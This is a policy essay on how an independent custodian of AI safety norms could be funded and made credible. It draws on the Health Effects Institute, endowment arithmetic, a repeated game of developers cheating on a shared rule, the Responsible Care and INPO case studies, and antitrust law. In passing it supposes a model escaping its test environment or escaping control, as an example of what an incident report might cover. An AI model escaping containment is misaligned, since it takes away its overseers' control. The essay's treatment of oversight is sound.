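The US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle and engine makers it regulates set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Boston, in 1980 because neither side trusted the other's research on vehicle pollution. They pay equal shares of its core budget, around $5 million each in recent years. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, who had been the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal and was unlikely to seem beholden to anyone.

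The institute also separates its scientists from its sponsors. One committee chooses and oversees the studies, and the results are reviewed by another committee that had no part in choosing them. The institute publishes the findings whether or not they suit the sponsors, and it does not recommend policies.

The Health Effects Institute faced its best-known test in the late 1990s. Two large studies had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on them to set strict new limits. Industry groups wanted to check the data, but the original researchers had promised confidentiality to the people they studied. The institute arranged for a new team to reanalyse the data under the same promise. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results. The companies that provided half of the institute's funding kept paying, even though the findings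 were unfavourable to them.

Equal shares worked well here because the sponsors wanted different answers, so the institute would have lost one by favouring the other. Equal shares do not protect a body when both sponsors want the same thing. This is a real danger in AI, because a government may be as eager as its companies to win the AI race. Wallsten quotes President Trump calling AI dominance "a national security imperative". If such a government paid half of a custodian's budget and the country's developers paid the rest, both might want the custodian to interpret the rules leniently.

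A better match might be between developers and the organisations that would bear the cost of a failure, such as insurers or large customers. But strict matching has another weakness, because if each side pays only as much as the other, a body that loses $5 million from one side can lose $10 million in total.

### What an endowment costs

An endowment is a fund that an organization invests so that part of the returns can cover its costs. If the organization spends 4% of the fund each year, the remaining returns should roughly keep the fund's value up with inflation in the long run. A custodian with a yearly budget of $50 million would need an endowment of $1.25 billion ($50 million divided by 0.04).

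Wallsten proposes a much smaller endowment of $250 million for a research institute with about fourteen resident scholars. The institute would spend about $12 million a year, which is 4.8% of the fund. At a more cautious rate of 4%, it could spend only $10 million a year, and keeping its budget would require a $300 million endowment. Wallsten suggests that frontier developers provide the money, but donors would have no board seats, no veto and no right to take the money back. The institute would also stagger its trustees' appointments and publish its conflict-of-interest rules.

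Wallsten says that the companies would then have no way to withdraw support or retaliate against findings they disliked. This is more plausible for his institute than for a custodian, since his scholars would not need access to AI models. A developer could punish an endowed custodian by delaying its assessors' access to models or by hiring the assessors away. Donors would also influence the choice of the first trustees. Wallsten accepts this, and cites research finding that political control over an agency is strongest when its founders design it.

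Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, is funded by an irrevocable trust that people often mistake for an endowment. Wallsten puts the trust at $280 million, of which Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back if the board rules against it, which protects the board from sudden retaliation. But the board was designed to spend the money, not to live on the returns. Meta expected the first $130 million to last about six years, or nearly $22 million a year. To spend that much indefinitely at a 4% draw, the board would need about $540 million, and $280 million would support only $11 million a year. Unless the board finds another source of income, Meta's influence is likely to grow as the trust runs down.

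An endowment also exposes a custodian to the stock market. If a $1.25 billion fund fell by a fifth, a custodian that strictly spent 4% of the fund's current value each year would have to cut its budget from $50 million to $40 million. Many endowments soften the shock by spending a percentage of the fund's average value over several years. With a three-year average, the custodian would have almost $47 million to spend in the first year after the fall.

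Money does not protect a body from its host institution either. Wallsten recounts that Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, although the institute had won a grant of up to £13.3 million in 2018. The faculty that housed the institute had frozen its fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew staff contracts. The institute blamed administrative friction, while some accounts also mention controversies around its director.

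The strongest argument against a full endowment is that it may protect a bad custodian as well as a good one. A custodian that the parties no longer trusted could keep paying its staff and issuing rulings for decades. Wallsten wants outside reviewers to examine his institute, and says it should change or close if its research has informed no decisions after five years. A custodian's founders could let a large majority of the parties move the endowment to a successor, as long as no group of developers could do so alone.

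### How long a reserve lasts

Few founders will have $1.25 billion, so most custodians will depend on continuing payments and should keep a reserve. Suppose a custodian spends $50 million a year, has $50 million in reserve, and gets 40% of its budget from one developer. If that developer leaves after an unfavourable ruling, the custodian loses $20 million a year. The reserve can fill that gap for two and a half years, assuming the custodian cuts nothing and earns nothing on the reserve.

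A reserve of one year's budget can cover lost funding for 12 months divided by the share of the budget lost. If no company paid more than 20% of the budget, the reserve would last at least 60 months after one left. But companies that share a grievance may leave together, so a limit on each company's share protects the custodian less than it seems to. If two companies that each paid 40% left, the reserve would last only 15 months.

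Thirty months is long enough to recruit a new payer or negotiate the old one's return, and it lets the directors reach the next ruling without panicking. A custodian that saved 5% of its budget every year would need twenty years to save one year's spending, so founders should provide the reserve at the start, when enthusiasm is high and no one yet has a grievance against the custodian.

### Philanthropy as founding money

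Foundations can provide that kind of money faster than governments and do not need every developer to agree. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, estimate that private American foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. They call this a rough minimum because their database has gaps and they left out direct corporate gifts. Even so, an endowment of $1.25 billion would be about four times the total they counted, so foundations are more likely to fund a custodian's first years than to provide its permanent income.

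The money is also concentrated. Wallsten's survey of AI governance organisations puts the total funding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology through 2025 at more than $100 million, with Open Philanthropy as the main funder. That is as much as Harris and Deb estimate all American foundations granted for AI governance over a slightly earlier period. Wallsten considers such dependence on a foundation as dangerous as dependence on a government, even when the funder means well. Researchers who hope for a grant from the same foundation may also be slow to criticise it or the bodies it supports.

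Many of the largest donors have had ties to frontier developers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy's head joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Elon Musk, who donated to the Future of Humanity Institute, co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. The OpenAI Foundation, potentially one of the field's richest funders, owned about a quarter of OpenAI's business after its restructuring in 2025.

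None of this proves that a donor has interfered with anyone's research. Some of these people probably invested in developers for the same reason they funded safety work, because they thought early on that AI would be powerful and dangerous. But a rival developer would have reason to doubt a custodian whose main donor owned shares in Anthropic, just as many Americans doubted Pugwash because of Cyrus Eaton. A custodian could refuse all such money, but it would lose many of the donors who care most about its work. It would be more practical to accept irrevocable gifts from them early, publish their holdings, and limit any one donor to perhaps a fifth of total funding. Foundations with no stake in AI could pay for the assessments, where suspicion would do the most damage.

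Harris and Deb want foundations to go much further and create an international institution before governments agree on one. Their Interim International AI Institution would bring together 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years. It would help governments write compatible laws, draft standards and coordinate research, and could then pass to the United Nations. They put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars. At $45 million, the institution would have about $270,000 a year for each of 55 experts, including offices and travel. That is a good academic budget, but frontier developers pay many of their researchers far more.

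The main argument for the plan is speed, since governments can take years to agree on a treaty and a budget. Harris and Deb also think few governments want to restrain their own AI companies before others do, so someone else may have to pay for the first steps. They acknowledge that "philanthropic wealth is never apolitical" and call for checks on the funders' power. Deb was then a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology, so he knew the field but also had a professional interest in a larger role for donors.

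Two precedents show that private money can sustain an existing international body, which is easier than creating a new one. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, about 9% of its budget, and was its second-largest donor after the United States. But member states had already been running the organisation for seventy years. In 1997 the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion to UN causes. He set up a separate foundation to handle the gift, and UN officials kept control over how the UN used the money. An interim AI institution would have no member states to run it in its first three years, so its donors would in practice choose the people meant to restrain them.

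The planned transfer to the UN would reduce the donors' influence but would not make the income secure. Turner made his pledge because the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in UN dues to protest how the UN spent its money.

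## When do competing firms keep to shared safety rules?

Secure funding lets a custodian rule against a company, but it does not give the company a reason to obey. Two AI developers may both want a rule that every new model wait for outside tests, yet each may be tempted to break it.

### Why a firm breaks a rule it wants

Suppose two developers decide in each round, which might last six months, whether to keep this rule. The table gives one developer's payoff for a round.

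| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cheats | 5 | 1 |

If the firms play only once, each does better by cheating whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps to the rules, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, though both would have preferred 3. The temptation to cheat is stronger here than in the example based on Kydd's model, where a developer preferred to wait if it was sure its rival would too.

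When the rounds repeat, a developer that cheats today can lose its rival's cooperation later. Suppose each developer keeps the rule until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then cheats for good. Let d be the weight a developer puts on the next round; if d is 0.5, a point next round is worth half a point now. Keeping the rule forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). If the rival discovers cheating after one round, the cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the rule is at least as good as cheating if d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

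If discovery takes four rounds, the cheating firm scores 5 points in each of those rounds before its rival reacts. Keeping the rule is then the better choice only if d to the fourth power is at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.84. In general, a point in the round when the rival reacts must be worth at least half a point today.

A custodian can therefore change a company's decision just by finding breaches sooner. For a developer with a d of 0.8, keeping the rule is worth 15 in total. Cheating is worth 14.8 if discovery takes three rounds and 16.8 if it takes four, so this developer keeps the rule only if the custodian catches cheating within three rounds.

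In this version of the game, one breach ends the agreement for everybody, which is harsh on companies that kept it. A custodian might prefer to fine the cheat and keep the agreement going. To deter the same developer, the fine would have to be 2.5 points if it came after one round, but 14.4 points, or nearly five rounds of normal payoff, if it came after four. If detection is slow, the fine would have to be so large that companies would probably never agree to it.

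### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that a breach brings only a temporary gain. In AI, a single early release might win customers, data and staff that the developer keeps after its rivals find out. If the cheat gets 2 in every round after discovery instead of 1, d must be at least 2/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If the cheat still gets 3, it does as well after discovery as an honest developer, so no d below 1 is high enough. If an early release would give a developer a decisive lead, the custodian has to check the model before release, because any later penalty will come too late.

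The value of d depends on more than patience. A developer running out of money, or expecting the race to be over in two years, has little reason to care about the tenth round. A d above 0.5 does not guarantee cooperation either. If each developer expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best reply in every round, so each also needs some reason to expect the other to cooperate at the start.

The game also leaves out mistakes. A custodian that wrongly accused an honest developer could set off the same collapse as a real breach, so speed is useful only if the findings are accurate.

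### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to police itself with almost no penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme the following year, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989.

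According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the chemical companies acted together because a careful company could do little to repair its reputation alone. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash points out that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

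Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

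King and Lenox considered two ways such a programme could fail. Polluting companies might join to hide behind the good reputation of the others, and companies might make less effort once they had joined. To find out whether either happened, they studied toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

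Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but the pace of improvement rose after 1990 only among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to those companies.

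The finding that members improved more slowly is weaker than people often assume. It disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they measured their emissions more honestly. The results are stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

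Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, aiming to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Their method relied on a company's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey helps persuade a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. An early draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no reduction from membership, and in several versions of the analysis members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to similar plants. That would cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress. The published article put the average increase in pollution at about 16%.

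The estimates changed too much between drafts to be precise, and the method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread to the company's other plants. But the draft also found that companies that had more difficulty cutting pollution were more likely to join. A simple comparison therefore makes the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for this and still found no benefit on average.

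In separate work, the same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. If that is right, it is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and draws publicity, whereas extra emissions cost the company little and rarely make the news.

### Certification without much effect

King and Lenox concluded that "informed outsiders" might have to check on members and penalise those that shirked. The association partly adopted this approach, and from 2005 it required every participant to get a certificate from an outside auditor. According to a government report that King cited in an article for the Tuck School of Business, his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise.

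Later studies give little sign that certification worked. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant change in the accident record across 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit, but the emissions result is harder to dismiss.

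The reason may lie in the codes themselves, since an auditor can truthfully certify that a company has a plan for reducing waste even if its waste is growing. Certification also did little to increase penalties. In Gujarat, honest audits cut pollution mainly at the plants that had most to fear from the regulator. An AI custodian that certified developers' testing procedures without looking at the test results could easily have the same problems.

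### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government rules. That December the companies that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They chose a retired admiral, Eugene Wilkinson, as INPO's first chief executive, partly because the nuclear navy had an excellent safety record, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

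Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known study of INPO. Rees interviewed well over a hundred people and described safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling. Industry officials told him that each company had behaved like an "independent barony". After the accident, they realised that a careless company anywhere in the country could destroy the business of all the others.

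The oil spill commission drew on Rees in its 2011 description of how INPO worked. At that time 26 companies operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about twenty members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying site data, two weeks at the plant and another week or two reviewing its findings. It watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at how managers had responded to earlier mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to work just to tick boxes.

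INPO gave every site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out all the grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A grade of 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites received a 1, and INPO congratulated only those sites at a larger dinner. One former executive compared the top grade to an Academy Award.

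Plants with better grades also paid lower insurance premiums. Nuclear plants insured their property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had ever tried.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also backed INPO. INPO did not publish its reports, but it told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. Its power became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors had reported problems since December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more visits, with little success. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut, and a panel INPO convened condemned the owner's plan to restart it. Several top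 executives lost their jobs in 1988.

More than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals at Peach Bottom, though the case is usually described as a success. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations detected the problem quickly, but the company did not act until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued an order. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet."

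### INPO's critics

American nuclear plants became much safer in the three decades after 1979, with sharp falls in automatic emergency shutdowns and in workers' collective exposure to radiation. It is harder to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at once, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

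Critics have attacked INPO's secrecy and its funding. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accused it of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and asked whether an industry-funded body could be impartial. In the 1990s Public Citizen, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, obtained confidential INPO reports for 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported the group's claim that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half the problems in INPO's reports. For example, INPO had listed 35 failings in the training and qualification of operators, while the NRC addressed 13. The NRC replied that INPO also examined matters unrelated to public safety. Public Citizen opposed nuclear power, and nobody could independently confirm that the reports were genuine.

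If the comparison was accurate, INPO's inspectors had apparently found more problems than the government had, but the public could not learn about those problems from either body. In 1994, the NRC reviewed an INPO report on the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and found the two bodies' assessments broadly consistent. It also found that its staff had not read the report, although the NRC's own rules required them to.

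In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through most of the reactor vessel's lid in one place. A U.S. House member later said at a hearing that less than half an inch of metal had remained and that the NRC had missed the corrosion for years. INPO's regular inspections had not prevented it either.

Other critics doubted that the regulator posed much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, argued in the 1990s that the NRC let serious safety problems continue for years. It counted 76 high-priority improvements that plants had not yet made, and took its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987. The report is openly hostile to the industry, but it relies mostly on the NRC's own documents. If it is right, either INPO needed less government pressure than Rees thought, or the rare shutdown frightened companies enough to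 make up for otherwise lax supervision.

### What INPO had that Responsible Care lacked

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Most people did not distinguish between companies | An accident at one plant threatened all of them |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | A team of about twenty visited every two years |
| Sanctions | Expulsion was possible but had never happened | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator |
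| Number of firms | About 180 members in an industry of some 1,500 | All 26 operators |
| Direct rivalry | Many competed for the same customers | Most had long been regional monopolies |

A shared reputation cannot explain the difference, because the nuclear and chemical industries both had one. It gave companies a reason to start a programme but also let members that did little benefit from the others' efforts. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. The nuclear companies' shared risk was probably larger, since another meltdown could have closed every plant, while few people expected the government to shut down the chemical industry.

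Outside inspection alone does not seem to be enough, since certification changed little in the chemical industry. The remaining explanations are sanctions, the small number of firms and the lack of rivalry, but we cannot tell from two cases which mattered most. These factors also reinforced one another. It is easier for 26 chief executives than for 180 to meet in one room and remember who got a bad grade the year before. Executives could also lend engineers to a struggling company more willingly when it sold electricity in another state and could not take their customers.

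The NRC's chair, Shirley Ann Jackson, warned in 1996 that growing competition in the electricity industry might lead companies to cut spending until safety suffered. Many states opened their electricity markets in the following years, but the oil spill commission judged in 2011 that INPO had helped companies maintain their performance. An established system can apparently survive some competition, though starting one among fierce rivals is likely to be harder.

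Competing firms may do a poor job of checking themselves, as some investment banks did. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that left large banks to assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. In 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### How frontier developers compare

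Like the nuclear companies, frontier developers are few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room and would notice if one were absent. They also share a reputation to some extent, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But customers know the developers by name and can switch between them. The other companies might gain business after a moderate accident, so they have less incentive to help a careless rival than the nuclear companies had.

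AI developers compete directly for customers, investors and researchers, so INPO's system of borrowed inspectors would be difficult to copy. A developer would not want a rival's engineers to spend two weeks studying its unreleased model. A custodian would therefore need mostly permanent, well-paid staff. INPO matched industry salaries and had a budget of $99 million in 2010, or nearly $4 million for each member company. Skilled AI researchers cost considerably more than nuclear engineers.

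AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. INPO could visit every two years because reactors stay in one place and their designs change slowly. If a round of the game lasts six months, a developer inspected every two years could cheat for four rounds before anyone notices, and may have replaced the model by then. Inspectors would have to be present almost continuously or examine each model before release.

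Frontier AI developers do not face most of the sanctions that gave INPO its strength. No mutual insurer sets their premiums according to a common safety grade. Reading out poor grades would embarrass their chief executives, but King and Lenox's evidence suggests that embarrassment alone does little, and it may do even less among rivals who already criticise one another in public. No single regulator can shut down all the developers, because they operate under different governments.

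Oil companies are in some ways a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the oil spill commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling modelled on INPO. It acknowledged that oil companies were less united than nuclear operators, worked in changing conditions and would worry about revealing secrets to competitors. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised the same difficulties, and added that joint action by oil executives would raise more competition-law problems than joint action by regulated utilities. The commission thought the government could make up for some of this by making membership a condition of drilling, since the oil lay under federal waters. AI developers need no federal lease to train a model, although a government could make membership a condition of its own contracts.

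The commission also insisted that the new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group.

Most of INPO's board members were senior executives from the companies it inspected, so it was not neutral in the sense used earlier. This worked tolerably well because none of them had much to gain from an unfair ruling against another. Alygn, a Texas company that wants to run a forum for AI laboratories, argues that rival developers cannot coordinate without a neutral go-between. Alygn has an obvious interest in saying so, but the comparison with INPO supports the milder claim that the more directly members compete, the less they can rely on one another's executives to judge them fairly.

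### The cost of going first

A developer that accepts outside checks before its rivals do gets 0 in the game while they get 5. If the assessors publish faults, its models may also look more dangerous than unexamined ones, just as chemical companies that measured honestly may have looked dirtier than those that did not. This first-mover disadvantage can stop a norm from starting even when every company would be better off with it.

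*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the same problem for research. If only one laboratory adopts stricter standards of evidence, it bears the burden alone. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim. One person coded the papers, and with so small a sample the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%, but they were evidently not yet normal.

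Going first can still be worthwhile if rivals are likely to follow. Suppose neither developer keeps the rule, so both get 1 in each round. One of them, with a d of 0.8, starts to keep it and announces that it will stop after two rounds unless its rival joins. It gets 0 for two rounds, then 3 in each later round if the rival joins or 1 if it doesn't. This is worth trying if the chance that the rival joins is at least 28%. If the developer allows four rounds instead, the chance must be at least 72%.

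A short deadline also works better on the rival, which earns 5 in each round it delays and so has no reason to join early. But the rival must believe the deadline is real. A developer that has praised outside testing in public may find it embarrassing to stop, so the threat to stop may not be credible. The tactic is also risky if two rounds are long enough for the rival to gain a decisive lead.

The nuclear companies largely avoided having to keep safety rules alone because they all joined INPO soon after the same frightening accident. Developers could also start together without waiting for a disaster. Each could give a custodian a signed promise that takes effect only when certain named rivals have signed too. Choosing which rivals to name would be difficult, because a long list lets one reluctant company block the agreement, while a list that omits a leading developer would leave the others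 waiting for tests while that developer releases its models.

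## Can rival firms agree on safety limits without breaking competition law?

Signed promises like these would also be strong evidence for anyone suing the developers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Customers who prove a breach can recover three times what they lost, and executives can go to prison for the most serious breaches. A developer may delay a model on its own for almost any reason, but it risks breaking the law if it agrees with a rival that both will delay.

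Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts apply the Act in two ways. They condemn some agreements "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any harm, and a company's explanation hardly matters. Price fixing is the usual example, and a bare agreement to limit output is another. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and a company with a good explanation may win.

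### Sharing a test, sharing a warning and slowing down

Suppose five developers adopt the same method for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but each still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. The shared method makes it easier for customers to compare models, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little wrong. The court would be more suspicious if the method favoured one developer's models or cost more than a small company could afford.

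Incident reports are also fairly safe if they stay technical. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, said companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covered technical information such as threat signatures, not prices, costs or business plans. A report on how a model escaped its test environment is similar. But if the report adds that the developer has delayed the model's launch from March to June, rivals learn that they have three more months before it launches.

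If developers agree to slow down, they limit what they produce, because customers get better models later. The developers would say they acted for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided otherwise.

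AI developers might reply that a model that escapes control is a worse product, so safety is part of the quality they compete on. No court has ruled on that argument for AI. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the engineers' case arguably bars the agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

An agreement to wait for outside tests is harder to classify. It delays releases, but only as a by-product of the testing. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, courts allow such a restriction if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. If a test takes two weeks, a two-week wait would be much easier to defend than a six-month one.

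### When the standards body pays

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers is a non-profit that publishes safety codes, and nearly every state had adopted its boiler code. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until Hydrolevel, a small rival, began selling one with a time delay. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer.

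A McDonnell & Miller vice-president, John James, was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking whether a time delay was acceptable. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and the society's staff passed it to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, on the society's letterhead, implied that a device with a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

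Hydrolevel complained, and a committee of the society reviewed the complaint. By then James chaired the subcommittee. He stayed out of the final vote but helped draft a critical sentence of the new reply. Hydrolevel's business failed, and the company sued.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although it had gained nothing and its leaders had not known of the plan. The majority reasoned that the volunteers involved had appeared to speak for the society, and that a body facing liability would supervise its volunteers better. The dissenters thought it unfair to make a non-profit pay triple damages for what volunteers had done for their own employers.

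This case concerns interpretation, which any custodian of AI norms would have to do. A developer's employee could do similar damage by drafting an opinion that a rival's test was inadequate, even after stepping aside from the vote.

### When the company pays

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) also began with a safety code, the National Fire Protection Association's model code for electrical wiring, which many state and local governments adopt. The code approved steel tubing for protecting wires in buildings, and Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, wanted its product approved too. Specialist panels supported the change, but the association's members still had to vote on it at their 1980 annual meeting.

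Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel tubing, and other steel companies packed the meeting with 230 new members. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Allied argued that it had really been lobbying governments, since governments would adopt the code. American competition law generally allows rivals to campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt competition. The Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that this protection did not cover Allied's conduct, because the association was a private body whose members had their own economic interests. Allied had kept to the association's rules, but the Court held that this was no defence.

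AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause, but they cannot privately agree to the same pause while they wait for an answer. The case also shows the limits of open membership, since Allied packed the vote by using the fact that anyone could join the fire association.

### The 2004 protection

Congress gave standards bodies some relief from antitrust law in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the FTC of that work and then loses a suit over it, it owes only actual damages rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus.

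The Act's limit on damages does not protect the companies and people who take part in the standards body. If a customer proved a loss of $10 million, the body would owe at most $10 million plus legal costs, while a developer on its committee might owe $30 million. The protection covers interpreting a voluntary standard and checking products against it, so it would apply to several of a custodian's tasks. It would not cover a private agreement among the developers to train fewer models. A board on which the five largest developers could block any change might also fail the test of balance.

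### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors treat most standards as harmless if everyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. A shared testing method could meet all four conditions. A compulsory safety limit would fail the third, so the Commission would have to examine its effects. It could still be lawful if the benefits to consumers outweighed the harm and the limit went no further than necessary.

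The Commission has already punished companies for agreeing to limit technical progress. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing it. All three made systems that clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They had agreed on details such as the size of the tank so that no company's system would clean much better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their standardising the filler neck or developing dosing software together.

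AI developers would have a more sympathetic case than the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected people. But the developers' agreement would also restrict technical development among rivals, and they would have to prove that it was necessary.

### What a neutral body can do about the risk

A custodian can admit any developer that meets published criteria, and limit votes so that no company or industry can control a decision. It can also have its own staff draft and decide rulings. When it receives a complaint about a company, it should notify the company, hear its answer and record the reasons for the ruling. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone links to two securities dealers and had not explained why. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable mainly because it had given the dealers no notice or hearing.

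Pooling data is harder with so few companies. The American agencies once said they would normally not challenge surveys of health-care prices and costs if a third party ran them, the data was over three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25% of it. They have since withdrawn that assurance. Five AI developers would barely have met the minimum, and the largest would probably have accounted for more than 25% of a figure.

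Rivals can make an illegal agreement through a neutral go-between. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly knew that their rivals were also giving the software private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. A custodian that collected every developer's release plans and recommended a date to each would run the same risk.

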